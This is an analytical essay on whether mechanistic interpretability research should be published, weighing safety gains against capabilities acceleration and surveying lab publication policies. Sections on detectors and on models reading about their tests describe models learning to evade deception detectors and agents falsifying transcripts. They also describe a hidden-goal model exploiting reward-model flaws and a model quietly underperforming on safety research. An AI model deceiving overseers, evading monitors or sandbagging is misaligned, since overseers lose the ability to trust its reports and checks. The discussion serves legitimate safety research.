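The induction test has become a routine way to try out new designs. *Geometric SSM* (2025) compares a new state space model with Mamba's on the original task and on a harder version, in which the cue is a sequence of tokens instead of a single one. *Kaczmarz Linear Attention* (2026) uses associative recall with several questions per text, training models on 256 tokens and then testing them on up to eight times as many. This influence is lasting but probably modest, because designers can learn from such a test that something is wrong but not how to fix it.

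A recent finding could start the process again. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) studies hybrid models, in which only some of the layers use ordinary attention. Those layers look up the information, but the other layers, which take less compute, help determine what to look for. Someone designing the next hybrid could use this, for example, to decide how many layers of each kind to include.

### Whether understanding can be separated from capability

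The small effects so far may only mean that interpretability is not yet very good. A researcher who gave Hobbhahn and Chan an opinion, and signed only as Lucius, took this view and thought that safety would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without training, that was roughly as good as GPT-2. Anyone who could do that could probably build far better models than today's, since developers had found existing designs largely by guesswork. A commenter on the post made a similar point about quantum mechanics, which can't be separated into one part for reactors and another for bombs.

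Hobbhahn and Chan partly agreed. They thought that tools more useful for alignment would probably also help capabilities more. But that help could grow in proportion and still be small. A world with somewhat more capable and much better understood models might be safer than one where developers rely on scale and trial and error.

Another commenter thought the relative sizes of the fields favoured openness, because far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities. In the logarithmic formula for progress, one more researcher in a field of n adds about k/n. If 500 people work on interpretability and 50,000 on capabilities, a paper worth one extra researcher to each field adds about k/500 to progress in interpretability and k/50,000 to progress in capabilities, a hundred times less.

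However, a larger field also contains more people who might find a use for the paper. Suppose each of the N people in a field has a small chance q of turning it into an advance worth one extra researcher. The field can then expect about qN advances, each worth k/N, so the total is

qN × k/N = qk.

The size of each field cancels out of the calculation, leaving how easily people in each field can use the paper and how much each field's progress is worth. On this view, a paper about how a model represents dishonesty is fairly safe to publish, because it gives someone designing a faster model little to work with. A paper about how models retrieve information is riskier. The calculation assumes that uses are rare and don't overlap. If many people would have the same idea, only the first adds much, and the smaller field's advantage partly returns.

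James Payor made a different argument against publication in the comments. He thought interpretability gives people some slack by helping them understand models a little better, and capabilities researchers use up that slack by building something more complicated. The hybrid models fit this description quite well. Interpretability researchers had spent years learning how attention retrieves information, and then needed new studies such as *Who Asks, Who Answers* to learn how retrieval works when other layers are involved.

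Payor also doubted the value of using papers to attract people. A fascinating paper can draw someone into interpretability, but it can just as easily give an architecture designer an idea. As an example, he mentioned Hyena, a design closely based on H3. He was glad to have read Anthropic's papers on Transformer circuits but still expected that publishing them had been harmful. Another commenter was surprised that he saw so little benefit, because they thought getting many researchers absorbed in the subject could be hugely valuable.

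Nanda, who had helped write the induction heads paper, told Hobbhahn and Chan that he wanted a large field with many academics in it. He accepted that some of them would be excited about making models more capable, and considered "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard. He was concerned about direct effects on capabilities, and gave induction heads as an example. But he thought that researchers who tried to trace every indirect effect, including the effects of a larger field, would be paralysed.

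The new researchers' work will also have side effects. A commenter with students at the University of Melbourne expected academics who moved into interpretability to choose work that was also useful for capabilities, because it would be interesting and likely to bring them status. The commenter still wanted to recruit them aggressively, since they would otherwise publish ordinary capabilities papers. If that is right, recruiting them reduces harm as long as their interpretability papers do less harm than the papers they replace. This argument does not apply to people who would otherwise have worked on another safety subject or outside AI.

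According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Olah accepted in 2019 that interpretability would probably speed up capabilities, but was willing to bet that the benefits were greater. He thought the main question was whether people who understood their models could design better ones than an automated search could. If they could, capabilities would advance faster, but developers would also get used to understanding what they build, which he expected to help alignment considerably. If they couldn't, interpretability would not provide that benefit or speed up capabilities, but it would still be useful for auditing.

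H3 is a small test of this idea. Fu and colleagues worked much as Olah had hoped, finding out why a model failed and then designing a remedy. The faster kind of model spread afterwards, but understanding a model before building it did not become normal. In this case there was some of the harm without the benefit, though Olah had in mind a change across the whole field, which one design could hardly bring about.

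Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supported interpretability research and wanted the field to grow. In 2023 he guessed that it was not close to any insight that would greatly improve capabilities, but he expected this to change if the research succeeded. He thought researchers would begin to come across serious improvements to capabilities before their work was good enough to make a real difference to safety, and that they would need to be working in private before then.

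Soares's warning is hard to check against past publications because a few findings probably account for most of the effect on capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan point out that someone who publishes five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of a major one. If each paper had a 1% chance of greatly boosting capabilities, there would still be a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the first hundred did so. If Soares is right, that rate will rise as the research improves, so early papers are a poor guide to later ones.

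The discussion contained little evidence of how much capabilities researchers actually learn from this literature. Two commenters discussed a bet on whether any of Olah's work would be among the ten things that machine-learning engineers most often recommend reading. The commenter who thought some of it might be asked for two-to-one odds. Casper suspected that the debate was somewhat beside the point, because much interpretability research might matter little to engineers of any kind, while training models on human feedback, which safety researchers had also worked on, was already changing the world.

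### Developers who train against a detector

Publication can also weaken the methods for finding faults in models. Machine learning developers normally keep some data out of training and use it as a test, because a model can score well on familiar examples without having learned anything general. Amodei thinks interpretability should have the same role in alignment. Training is meant to make a model behave well, and interpretability is an independent check on whether the training worked.

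He concludes from the comparison that developers should be very reluctant to train a commercial model directly on the output of interpretability tools, because the model may learn to produce good readings without actually improving. They should also avoid consulting the tools too often while adjusting the same model, because each change they make in response to a result leaks a little information about the test into the model, though much more slowly than direct training does.

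Suppose that a share p of the models a developer trains are deceptive, and that a detector misses a share m of these but never accuses an honest model. The probability that a model which passes is deceptive is

pm / (pm + 1 − p).

If 10% of models are deceptive and the detector misses 10% of those, about 1.1% of the models that pass are deceptive. If training against the detector raises the share it misses to 90%, about 9.1% of the models that pass are deceptive, which is close to the 10% expected without any test. The training might also make some models honest, which would bring the share of all models that are deceptive below 10%, but the developer could no longer use the detector to check whether this had happened.

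Hobbhahn and Chan feared that companies would train their models against published tools and benchmarks for detecting deception. The models might then avoid the kinds of deception that researchers had thought of but still be capable of others, so Hobbhahn and Chan wanted to keep some tests in reserve. Secrecy mainly protects tests that belong to outside auditors, though, because a company can also train against its own unpublished detector. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from looking for a detector's weaknesses. Serious attempts to fool a detector are easier to organise when the method is public, and Google DeepMind's simple probes had yet to face any.

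Some interpretability findings can also help people remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

### Models that read about their own tests

Hobbhahn and Chan expected future models to be able to browse the internet and understand writing about how the models work and how researchers measure their safety. Developers could filter out some of this material, but probably not all of it.

Models can read interpretability papers. Kimi describes a project in which K3 compared more than 20 astrophysics papers, reproduced their calculations and found inconsistencies in the published formulas. A model that can do this could probably follow a paper about a method for detecting deception. Some models also act as if they want to avoid detection. During the attack on Hugging Face, for example, agents tried to falsify their transcripts. In Anthropic's experiment on a model with a hidden goal, the model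 learned to exploit the flaws of reward models partly by reading about them.

None of this shows that a model has used a published interpretability paper to escape detection, and Hobbhahn and Chan offered no example. Knowing how a detector works may not be enough to evade it, since a model would also have to change its own activations in the right way while still doing its task. A model that reads the paper could do something simpler, such as behaving well whenever it recognises the test the paper describes.

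Keeping interpretability research away from models would also make it harder for them to help with that research. The AI agents that now test explanations of features need information about existing methods and where those methods have failed. A developer could give the literature to research agents and withhold it from other models, but only if it trained them separately and controlled what each could read online.

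### Publicity for AI

Interpretability papers can also add to excitement about AI, which brings money and people into capabilities work. Hobbhahn and Chan considered this a minor problem because they thought a new OpenAI model created far more excitement than research into how models work, and that interest in interpretability might even draw some researchers away from capabilities. This seems right for most papers, since few reach the public. Golden Gate Claude did, but it was only a version of a model that people could already use.

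Payor was more worried about researchers who try to attract as much attention as possible. Far more people and money are available to turn an idea into a better model than into a safer one, so he expected indiscriminate publicity to do more harm than good. He preferred to recruit through invitation-only workshops and by building a community of people who already want to work on alignment. That would avoid much of the risk, but workshop organisers mostly invite people they have heard of, and would miss many of the academics and engineers who have never considered safety research.

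## Deciding what to release and how widely

Most harms of publication depend on who reads the work, and authors have some control over that. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan recommend differential publishing, which means choosing how widely to share each finding based on its expected benefit and harm. If work could easily improve capabilities, authors would first show it to a few trusted people and organisations, while they would publish low-risk work widely.

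### Four audiences

Hobbhahn and Chan describe four ways to release a result, in order of increasing effort and readership. The most limited is a private draft, which authors send to people they expect to benefit from it and trust to keep it confidential. Hobbhahn and Chan call this the "floating google doc economy" and say it usually leaves out newcomers to the field. Private drafts therefore recruit hardly anyone, although an expert's comments can help a researcher who is already known.

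A post on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum is open to everyone, but probably has a larger share of readers who care about alignment than any other public outlet. Most of the people it recruits will already have some interest in AI safety. A preprint also reaches academics, who usually don't count even a good blog post as research. A conference paper has the widest and most varied readership, brings academic credit, and is the most likely to reach a machine-learning researcher who has never thought about safety.

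It is also the most likely to reach people who will use it to build stronger models. Hobbhahn and Chan say that most people in machine learning don't care about alignment, because they want to improve capabilities or their careers reward doing so. They give no figures, and one commenter was surprised by the claim. They add that the minority who do care may read the work more carefully.

A result can spread beyond the audience its authors chose. Nanda's work on grokking, in which a network suddenly learns a general solution long after memorising its training data, spread widely among academics after his Twitter thread about it went viral. Authors also can't take a result back, because readers may have saved the page, the Wayback Machine may have archived it, and anyone who remembers the method can reproduce the result. An author who is unsure risks less by starting with a small audience, since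 a private draft can still become a conference paper a year later.

### A simple rule

Let S be the number of people who would use a finding for safety and b the average benefit from each. Let C be the number who would read it with capabilities in mind and h the average harm from each. Release adds value if

S × b > C × h.

An author choosing between two audiences should count only the readers each option would add. If a paper is already on a forum, for example, the people who can read it there shouldn't affect the decision to submit it to a conference.

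The table applies the rule to three kinds of finding. All the numbers are illustrative, including the assumed reach of wide release, which is 1,000 safety readers and 10,000 capabilities readers. Benefit and harm are in the same arbitrary points.

| Finding | Benefit per safety reader | Harm per capabilities reader | Total benefit | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another circuit in a small model | 0.2 | 0.001 | 200 | 10 |
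| A method for detecting deception | 2 | 0.02 | 2,000 | 200 |
| An insight into model design | 1 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Hobbhahn and Chan consider basic insights the riskiest to publish, because these can change how developers design or train models. Detection methods such as probes seem less risky to them, and finding another circuit carries very little risk.

A paper describing another circuit may not interest many people, but the author can safely publish it anywhere. Newcomers often start with this kind of project. A detection method is also easy to approve for release, but any harm doesn't depend much on how many people read about it, because a single large developer that trains its models against the detector could make it useless for those models. The author could publish the method but hold back some test prompts. Newcomers could still reproduce the work on an open-weight model,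 and auditors would have some tests that no developer had trained against.

The insight into model design fails the test for wide release, and it also fails for a forum post once the author accounts for the chance that the post spreads. If the post reached only 800 safety readers and 400 capabilities readers, the benefit would be 800 and the harm 200. Now suppose there is a one in five chance that it goes viral and reaches the wider audience in the table. The expected benefit is 0.8 × 800 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 840, and the expected harm is 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 5,000 = 1,160. The author should keep the insight as a private draft for now.

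The rule leaves out the benefit of recruits, many of whom start as capabilities readers. Suppose one in 10,000 of those readers moves into interpretability, and each recruit is worth 2,000 points. Each capabilities reader then brings an average benefit of 0.2 points. That is ten times the harm per reader from the detection method, so reaching more of them strengthens the case for publishing that paper. The design insight still fails, because it does 0.5 points of harm per reader. For a risky paper, 0.2 is probably too high an estimate, because a safer paper might have attracted the same person.

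### Rare but very large harms

An average can hide the possibility of a very large harm. Hobbhahn and Chan give the example of a breakthrough in understanding superposition, which could let researchers interpret far more of a model but might also cut the computation Transformers need by a factor of ten.

Suppose a paper has an ordinary benefit of 1,000 points and an ordinary harm of 100, for a net gain of 900. Now add a one in 1,000 chance that it leads to a great increase in efficiency, which would do 2 million points of harm. The expected harm rises by 2,000, and the net gain of 900 becomes a loss of 1,100. The paper breaks even when that chance is about one in 2,200, and no author can estimate such a small chance precisely enough to know whether it is above or below that level.

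The benefits can be just as uneven. If the same breakthrough would also bring a safety benefit of 3 million points, the expected result is again a gain, of 1,900 points. Hobbhahn and Chan admit that this makes their argument hard to apply. They still think the form of a solution matters, and they expect a sparse coding method, such as a sparse autoencoder, to help capabilities less than a fundamental insight into Transformers would.

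They advise authors to be cautious by default and to ask someone more senior when in doubt. They also tell beginners not to worry much, because a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to do serious harm. One commenter preferred to withhold work only for a specific reason. He thought physicists had such a reason to withhold some research on materials for nuclear reactors, but that keeping physics secret because someone might somehow use it for a bomb would have achieved little. This is a sensible standard for most papers, but it depends on authors recognising the danger in time, and that time can be short. The induction heads research came out and inspired the design of H3 in the same year.

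### Publishing nearly everything

Richard, a researcher who gave Hobbhahn and Chan only his first name, thought it was clearly good to publish almost all mechanistic interpretability research. He considered the risk such a low priority that he assumed most objections came from moral rules against doing harm rather than from estimates of the consequences. Casper thought it might be especially important to publish methods that make a network easier to understand but worse at its task, since these are less likely to advance capabilities.

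Publishing openly is the best policy for newcomers, who can then read the same work as everyone else and help improve the field's tools. One commenter quoted an argument that interpretability is partly a technology, and that technologies such as cars and software libraries become good through thousands of small changes by the people who use them. The person quoted would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could look inside their models fairly easily five years from now. If progress depends on a single great insight instead, secrecy does less harm. The history of sparse autoencoders fits the pattern of many small changes better, since outside users found faults such as feature absorption and others designed remedies.

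### Choosing safer projects

Nanda told Hobbhahn and Chan that the choice of research matters more than the rules for publishing it. He thought that if publishing a result would do net harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. Casper also thought it was often better to avoid such work, because secret findings can still leak or be misused by the people who have them. He wanted anyone who takes on risky projects to have no financial stake in the results.

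Under this policy, newcomers can still read everything in the field, but they have fewer topics to choose from and may need an experienced person to tell them which topics are risky. Nanda also wanted researchers to gain status by understanding models rather than improving them. Newcomers learn what a field values from the work it praises, so such a norm could influence them more than a formal rule.

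Researchers have to predict the risk before they start, which is difficult. Nanda suggests asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to the understanding of models. Research on induction heads would probably have passed this test because it added a great deal to that understanding, even though Nanda gives it as an example of a direct effect on capabilities. A commenter expected that people would often learn only years after publication whether an insight had helped alignment or capabilities more. Nanda also makes exceptions, and considers a better understanding of superposition well worth the side effects.

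### Sharing within a trusted group

Soares told Hobbhahn and Chan that with "magic coordination powers" he would create a large interpretability community whose members shared research freely with each other but not with the rest of the world. They would promise not to use the results to advance capabilities until humanity understood intelligence well enough to do so wisely. Lucius wanted researchers to prepare for such sharing early, with vetting and confidentiality agreements, or at least agreements based on honour. He feared they would otherwise have to arrange this when they had the least time.

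Payor also favoured keeping research within a limited circle. When commenters asked how this could work across organisations, he replied that he mostly meant within a single research group, and that he had no better answer, especially for independent researchers and small organisations. He imagined a website where authors choose who can read their work and readers promise not to use it for capabilities without permission, but he couldn't picture it succeeding.

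This policy hurts newcomers the most. One reader of Hobbhahn and Chan's post had a paper almost ready, thought it might be risky, and offered to send it to the private group first if someone provided the link. But the "google doc economy" is a set of documents shared among people who trust one another, so a stranger can't join it through a link. Someone outside it may spend months on a problem that insiders have already solved. They also can't show that they understand the best methods, which makes it harder to earn the trust they need to join.

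Larger groups also find it harder to keep secrets. If each member has a 1% chance of revealing a finding in a given year, a group of 10 has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of keeping it secret for the year, but a group of 200 has only about a 13% chance. Soares wanted the community to be both large and closed, and these aims conflict.

Many members would also work for companies that build advanced models. Commenters disagreed about whether this matters at Anthropic. One suspected that interpretability researchers there want to impress the colleagues most excited about capabilities, while another thought the team chose its research almost independently. Neither gave evidence from inside the company, but a promise not to advance capabilities would be harder to keep in such a workplace.

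### Recruiting through invited workshops

Payor suggested research workshops with chosen guests as a safer way to recruit. Unlike a paper, a workshop can introduce newcomers to someone who might later supervise or recommend them. If organisers invited 20 newcomers and a tenth joined the field, that would be two recruits, compared with one from the 10,000 capabilities readers in the earlier example. But people who accept such an invitation are already interested in alignment, so more of them might have joined anyway.

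Invited workshops would most disadvantage newcomers whom no organiser knows or who can't afford to travel. Organisers could let anyone apply by submitting a small project, but applicants would need published methods and results to build on. Invited workshops therefore work best alongside plenty of low-risk public research. A trusted group would also need this research if it wanted to judge strangers by their work.

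### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) divides the company's research into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" and "alignment science". Anthropic generally does not publish capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress in capabilities. Alignment capabilities research develops new ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Alignment science tests whether models are really aligned, and includes mechanistic interpretability.

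When Anthropic presented the statement on LessWrong, a commenter asked whether the company should be more cautious about what it publishes. The commenter thought more interpretability research, and perhaps some research on training methods, should stay private. Hyena, the design based on H3, had just come out, and its designers had cited several results from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread as motivation.

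Olah replied that the company did not consider any research area "blanket safe to publish". It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating capabilities, and has a formal review procedure for difficult cases. He thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company regards as safe. This amounts to differential publishing. Outsiders can't tell how well it works, because they see only the papers Anthropic decides to release.

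In 2024 a LessWrong user complained that Anthropic had not committed to publishing its safety research. He wrote that the company had a huge safety team but had published only about five papers that year, besides a report on evaluations. He suspected that it was withholding work on supervising models and on protecting them against attack and misuse. People at Anthropic had said in podcasts that the company publishes its safety research. In his reply, Olah made release conditional on the benefits outweighing the risks, but the user pointed out that he did not promise the company would publish everything that met this condition.

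Other users offered more innocent explanations. Good research takes time, and some safety work, such as a description of successful jailbreaks, could be dangerous to publish. One user had heard that Anthropic had too few people with the knowledge and discretion to review work that was probably, but not obviously, fine to release. He believed this, but gave a 17% chance that in four years he would think it obvious that the company had avoided publishing alignment research because it wanted to win the race. His figure was low partly because he expected the truth to remain unclear.

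The complaint applies less to interpretability than to other safety research, because Anthropic has released much of its interpretability work as short notes, demonstrations and code. A count of papers would leave out much of this work, but it would also leave out any research that was never released.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy intended to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers needed several approvals before publishing, and certain papers had to wait six months, according to an Investing.com summary, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications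 to maintain AI edge* (2025).

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to the researchers, the company held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others and work that revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. There may be good reasons to delay a paper about a competitor's security flaws, but it is harder to find a safety reason for hiding that one's own model performs worse.

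Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the new rules would slow research everywhere. She found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting the structure of proteins, as readily under those rules. Her company makes AI tools for scientists and might benefit from such releases, but so would many university researchers.

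DeepMind's interpretability team continued to publish. Days before the Financial Times report, it released unfavourable results on sparse autoencoders, a method in which it had invested heavily, and in December 2025 it publicly explained its change of direction. Neither publication tests the rules severely, because disappointing results from a research method do not make a commercial product look bad.

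A later dispute concerns what DeepMind's staff may say outside their papers. In November, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that employees in London were increasingly frustrated by legally binding limits on their speech. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) describes clauses in staff contracts that permanently limit criticism. Google says this limit doesn't apply to people who have left and that new recruits now sign different terms, but researchers want the company to change the older contracts too.

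Such clauses could affect recruitment even if they never prevent a paper from being published. Newcomers depend on experienced researchers to tell them which methods have failed and which employers take safety research seriously. People with older contracts often have the most to tell, but they may stay quiet even if they doubt that the company would enforce a clause.

OpenAI has recently released findings that reflect badly on its own models, such as its November 2026 report that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research without disclosing it. This is good evidence that the company does not hide every embarrassing result. But voluntary releases don't give outsiders a commitment to hold a company to when it would rather keep the next result private.

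### Commercial interest and slow review

A company has a reason to withhold research that the simple rule ignores, which is that its competitors may use it. Let L be the company's commercial loss from publishing. Even a company that cares about everyone's safety as much as its own profits will publish only if

S × b − C × h > L.

If publishing a paper would bring the public a benefit of 1,000 and a harm of 200 but cause the company a commercial loss of 900, the company keeps the paper private, although the public would have gained a net 800. Publishing also helps the company hire, which reduces its loss, but probably not by enough to change the decision when the finding is valuable.

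Interpretability has been fairly open partly because it has had little commercial value. Amodei wants to use it to give Anthropic a commercial advantage. If he succeeds, competitors will invest more in the field, as he hopes, and there will be more jobs for newcomers. But each company will lose more by explaining its best methods, so companies may publish less for newcomers to learn from.

When a laboratory doesn't publish its research, outsiders often can't tell whether its reasons are commercial or about safety. Private sharing between laboratories could help to distinguish them. The user who complained about Anthropic in 2024 suggested that a laboratory could get most of the benefit of some research by sharing it privately with other laboratories, and would lose little except its commercial advantage. A company that refused to do this could hardly claim that safety was its only concern.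 Private sharing would make more models safer, but it wouldn't help newcomers to the field.

Review also takes time, and the delay can reduce a finding's benefit. Suppose a finding has a 90% chance of doing 1,000 points of good and a 10% chance of doing 5,000 points of harm. Publishing it immediately has an expected value of 900 − 500 = 400. Suppose also that a review stops half of the harmful findings and none of the good ones, but the delay reduces the benefit by a fifth. The expected value is then 720 − 250 = 470, so the review is worthwhile. If the delay reduces the benefit by two-fifths, the expected value is 540 − 250 = 290, and immediate publication is better.

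Six months is a long delay in this field. METR estimates that the length of software tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, so it would more than triple in that time. Three publications followed Cammarata's essay on neurons in under two months. If each had waited six months after the one before it, the exchange would have taken a year and a half. A newcomer on a 12-week programme could finish before a paper they needed came out.

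Queues can make this worse. If researchers submit ten papers a month and reviewers can assess only eight, 24 papers will be waiting after a year, which is three months' work for the reviewers. One user in the 2024 discussion suspected that busy researchers might not bother to submit their work for review. A laboratory could avoid much of this by publishing clearly low-risk papers, such as one describing another circuit in a small open model, without a full review.

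### A comparison with cryptography

Withholding research can be useful when it has a definite purpose, as a recent decision about cryptography shows. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

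*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure when people need time to protect their systems, but not slower research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a handful of AI laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in more cryptography. But the joint statement supports her on this point, since two companies independently found weaknesses within months.

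The same is probably true of many insights into model design. If a competitor would find one in six months anyway, keeping it secret delays the harm by six months at most. In cryptography, such a delay is valuable because newer standards that rely on different mathematics already provide a remedy, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027. No comparable remedy would make a more efficient model design harmless, so a delay helps only if safety researchers use the time well.

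Even a brief announcement reveals that something is possible, which a commenter on Anthropic's 2023 post thought is often most of what a competitor needs to reproduce it. The two companies disclosed that the weaknesses exist, which may encourage attackers to look for them but also gives other organisations a reason to change their systems.

The closest parallel in interpretability is a flaw in a detector that developers already use. A researcher who found a way for models to evade the detector could tell the developers privately, give them a fixed period to repair or replace it, and then publish the full method. Newcomers would wait a few months for the paper, but they would know it was coming.
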